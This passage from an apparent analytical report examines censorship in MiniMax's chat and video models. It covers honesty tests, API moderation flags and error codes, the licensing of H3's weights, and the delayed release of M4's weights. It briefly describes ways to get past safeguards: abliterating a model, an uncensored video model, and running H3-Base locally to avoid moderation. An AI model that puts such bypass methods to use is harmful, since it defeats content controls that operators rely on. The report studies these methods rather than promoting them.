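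The M2.5 study has no matching set of questions about other countries, so it can't show whether M2.5 is also unreliable on American or Indian politics. It does show differences between Chinese developers' models. According to the online summary, models from three other Chinese developers (GLM, MiMo and Kimi) got high honesty scores on the same questions, although Kimi showed some signs of censorship. A year earlier, Kimi's website had blocked many of the questions that Ablove and colleagues tried. Those questions were different and the model has probably changed since, but Kimi's developer may rely more on its service filter, whereas much of M2.5's censorship is in its weights.

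## June to December 2026: M3 answers more, and Hailuo's weights are released

In June 2026, soon after MiniMax released its chat model M3, reports appeared that it answered questions about Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang that other Chinese models refused. *MiniMax M3 Answers Questions Other Chinese AI Models Refuse* credited the discovery to users and a developer building a benchmark of political bias in Chinese models. ai-radar.it's *An Anomaly in the Landscape of Chinese LLMs* added that M3 behaved differently from other MiniMax models.

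These two articles probably count as one piece of evidence, because both rely on an unnamed bias benchmark. Neither gives the questions, M3's answers or a score. ai-radar.it describes an "in-depth analysis", whereas *MiniMax M3 Answers Questions Other Chinese AI Models Refuse* describes informal exchanges with no scoring method and warns that a few successful answers don't rule out restrictions. That warning seems right, and the evidence so far for M3's openness comes from informal tests.

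It is also unclear how good M3's answers were. M2.5 often gave false answers instead of refusing, so a reply from M3 is not enough to show that it addresses political topics openly.

### What the M3 tests may have missed

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared an Alibaba Qwen model with an abliterated copy. The copy no longer refused questions about 1989, but it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. M3 might similarly have become less likely to refuse while still giving the official position.

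Language can also affect the answers, and neither June article mentions which language the testers used. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, gave models the same statements in English, in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used on the mainland. A model from the American company Nvidia put the probability that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic at 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. Ko did not test MiniMax, but if changing the characters can reverse an answer, a good answer from M3 in English is weak evidence of what a reader in Shanghai would get.

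History questions may also miss the requests that Chinese models are most likely to refuse. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* changed only the setting of each request and found that Chinese developers' models refused much more often when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or invented country. Refusals depended more on whether a request would help people act together than on whether it supported or opposed the government. Even requests to organise peaceful pro-government rallies were refused more often. M3 could therefore describe the 1989 crackdown accurately and still refuse to write a leaflet for a march. The June articles mention no requests of this kind.

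*attempting to quantify chinese bias in open source llms* describes a project similar to the unnamed benchmark, though it may not be the same one. Its author used Wikipedia articles to generate 32,271 questions and asked several models 250 of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then rated each answer for bias from 1 to 5. The write-up discusses M2.7, an earlier MiniMax model, but gives no result for M3.

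M2.7 scored as far more biased than Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. This fits the March study, in which M2.5 was less honest than Qwen3-32B. M2.7 also showed bias on topics other than China. Asked whether an American programme in the Vietnam War was imperialist aggression, M2.7 called it typical of American imperialism and scored 4. A model from the French company Mistral replied that it depends on how one defines imperialism, and scored 1.

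The project's author told the judge to look for Chinese bias and counted differences from American and European models as bias, so the scores don't measure accuracy. Asking M3 the same 250 questions would still show whether its answers differ from M2.7's.

### Why M3 might answer more

*MiniMax M3 Answers Questions Other Chinese AI Models Refuse* offers two explanations. One is that MiniMax wants to compete abroad, where political refusals could lower M3's benchmark scores. But MiniMax already earned most of its revenue outside mainland China in 2025, and M2.5, released after that, still repeated the official position on Xinjiang. Foreign customers alone can't explain why M3 would differ from M2.5.

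Benchmarks don't seem to be much of a motive either. When MiniMax launched M3, it advertised the model's scores on coding, generating graphics and other tasks where refusing to discuss Tiananmen doesn't hurt performance.

MiniMax may have redone the later stage of training for M3, in which developers teach a model how to answer, and put less effort into political subjects. A change at this stage is a more likely cause than the other explanation, that MiniMax trained M3 on more international data. More international data could affect which views M3 picks up, but M2.5 already knew most of the facts.

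MiniMax could also have relied more on its service filter. A company can update a filter without retraining the model, and can apply stricter rules in China than abroad. No public evidence shows that MiniMax did this for M3, but the company's API does include a filter.

### The filter around MiniMax's API

MiniMax's developer documentation, *Chat Completions API (OpenAI-compatible)*, describes two flags in each M3 response. "input_sensitive" covers what the user sent, and "output_sensitive" covers what the model wrote. Each flag comes with a number for the type of content. The sample requests are harmless, such as a question about a cat on a diving board, so the flags are "false" and the type numbers are zero.

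The API can also return an error code, either 1026 for sensitive input or 1027 for sensitive output. MiniMax's list of error codes doesn't name a political category for either one, so a developer can't tell from the code whether the problem was politics, pornography or something else. MiniMax advises developers to change the input in both cases, even though 1027 concerns the model's output.

A bug report shows that the output check was running before M3 came out. On 8 April 2026, a user of DeerFlow, an open-source project from ByteDance, reported in *unprocessable_entity_error* (2026) that error 1027 kept interrupting a question-and-answer session. The user did not include the question, so the error could equally have come from political content, sexual content or a false alarm.

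When M3 streams an answer, each piece of text carries its own flags, so the filter may be able to stop an answer after the user has read the beginning, as the filters on some Chinese chat websites do. In the sample responses, the text also includes the reasoning M3 writes before its answer. If the filter checks this reasoning, a mention of Tiananmen there could block an answer that doesn't mention it.

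Suppose someone asks what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, once through MiniMax's API and once on a downloaded copy of the model. There are several possible results:

- The API returns 1026. The filter objected to the question, so the result gives no information about how the model would answer. The downloaded copy might answer truthfully, answer falsely or refuse.
- The API returns 1027. The model wrote something that the filter rejected, and the user of the downloaded copy would probably get to read it.
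- Both give the same evasive answer. The censorship is then probably in the weights.

A tester using only the API might record either error as a refusal by the model, although the model may not have refused.

*InfoOps Bench* tested whether Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would write social media posts based on factual claims critical of China. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 requests before K3 could answer. K3 wrote a post that kept the claim for about 24% of all 200 requests, compared with 88% for uncontroversial political claims. Excluding the blocked requests raises the rate to only about a third, so the filter explains only part of the gap. The study did not include a MiniMax model.

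Accessing a model through another company doesn't necessarily avoid the filter. The researchers used K3 through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and still encountered Moonshot's blocks. M3 is available through the American company Cloudflare, whose sample response contains MiniMax's sensitivity flags. Cloudflare probably forwards requests to MiniMax, because a company that ran the weights on its own machines would have little reason to include these flags.

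### Which parts of H3 people can download

In August 2026, MiniMax released weights for only one of the three parts of H3, the video model it sells as Hailuo 3.0. H3 makes clips of up to 15 seconds, with sound, from any mixture of text, images, video and audio. When MiniMax announced the model, it promised to release the weights "subject to applicable laws and regulations".

| Part | What it does | Availability |
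|---|---|---|
| H3-Context-IR | Turns the user's text, images, video and sound into a detailed prompt | Only on MiniMax's servers |
| H3-Base | Generates the video at 768p, a medium resolution | Downloadable |
| H3-Regenerate-2K | Remakes the video at a higher resolution | Only on MiniMax's servers for now |

In the model card's section on Context-IR, MiniMax says that an automated system checks the text, images and videos that users submit, as well as the detailed prompts that Context-IR writes from them. The system may block material that seems unlawful, pornographic or in breach of someone's rights. MiniMax acknowledges that the system sometimes blocks acceptable material and misses material it should block.

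This list has no political category, but like Hailuo's 2024 terms, it is broad enough to cover most videos of politicians. If Hailuo still blocks images of Xi Jinping, as it did in 2025, MiniMax could justify the block under this policy without mentioning politics.

People who run H3-Base on their own hardware and write their own detailed prompts can avoid these checks, but MiniMax strongly recommends using Context-IR or building a substitute. The workflow for high-resolution video starts with Context-IR and ends with Regenerate-2K, both of which run on MiniMax's servers. Anyone who follows it therefore still sends the prompt through MiniMax's moderation, even if they run the main model locally.

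Even without a filter, H3-Base might not produce a recognisable Xi. If MiniMax removed pictures of him from the training data, a prompt with his name might produce a video of a stranger rather than a refusal. Users might be able to get around this by supplying photographs, since one version of H3-Base accepts up to nine reference images. How the downloaded model handles Chinese leaders is still an open question. A good test would try names and photographs separately.

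MiniMax accepts that it can't control what people do with the weights. In a public Hugging Face discussion titled *Any License Question Ask here!*, it explains that developers can run and modify a released model independently. But on its API, MiniMax can enforce protections for minors, copyright measures, content controls and compliance with the law. In the same discussion, the creator of an uncensored version of another video model asked about uncensoring H3 and offering it on a website.

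### Who may use H3's weights

H3's licence does not cover the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. People there can apply to MiniMax for a separate licence, and they can use the API without one.

MiniMax says it excluded the United States because of the Hollywood studios' copyright lawsuit, and the other places because of changing rules on AI-generated video, including rules on depicting real people. It calls the exclusion temporary and says video models face more complicated regulation than text or code models, but it does not mention political content.

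*Minimax’s State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open* criticises the restrictions as unexpected for a free model. On Hugging Face, one user complained that MiniMax had promoted H3 as open without making the exclusions clear before release, and that the exclusions even covered use of the model's output. Another noted that the application form requires a company name, which a hobbyist may not have.

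Others doubted that MiniMax could enforce the licence, because nothing physically stops people in the excluded places from downloading the weights. MiniMax says it reviews how applicants plan to use the model before authorising them. But someone in the discussion told one user that applicants would get access automatically. If that is true, the review may be mostly a formality.

Although MiniMax's reasons are not political, the licence makes political testing harder. People in the excluded places who don't apply for a licence can use only the version that MiniMax moderates. A journalist in London would need MiniMax's permission to test whether the downloaded model would animate a photograph of Xi. One user asked whether researchers in these places would need a licence just to publish H3's output. In its reply, MiniMax addressed only a separate question about the website that hosted the application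 form.

### The delay to M4's weights

MiniMax launched its next chat model, M4, on 3 December 2026. 爱范儿's *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) reported that the weights would follow in a few weeks. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, the company wants to complete safety evaluations first, including some by outside organisations. It has also reduced some of the public model's cybersecurity abilities and plans a separate edition for approved security researchers.

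On 7 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) summarised a South China Morning Post report that MiniMax had delayed releasing M4's weights because it was worried the model could break encryption. The summary attributes successful attacks on several encryption algorithms to an M4 model. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) instead attributes them to MIM, a model that MiniMax has not released. CoinLab's account fits better with TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026), which was published ten days before M4 came out and described an internal model's attacks on experimental encryption schemes.

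"Delay" may be too strong, because MiniMax had set no firm date for releasing the weights. None of these reports links the wait to political content.

Until MiniMax releases the weights, outsiders can test M4 only as a hosted service. Even after the release, most people will have to use a copy on some company's servers, because M4 is too large to run at home. Its 2.74 trillion weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to four bits each, far more than a home computer can hold in memory.
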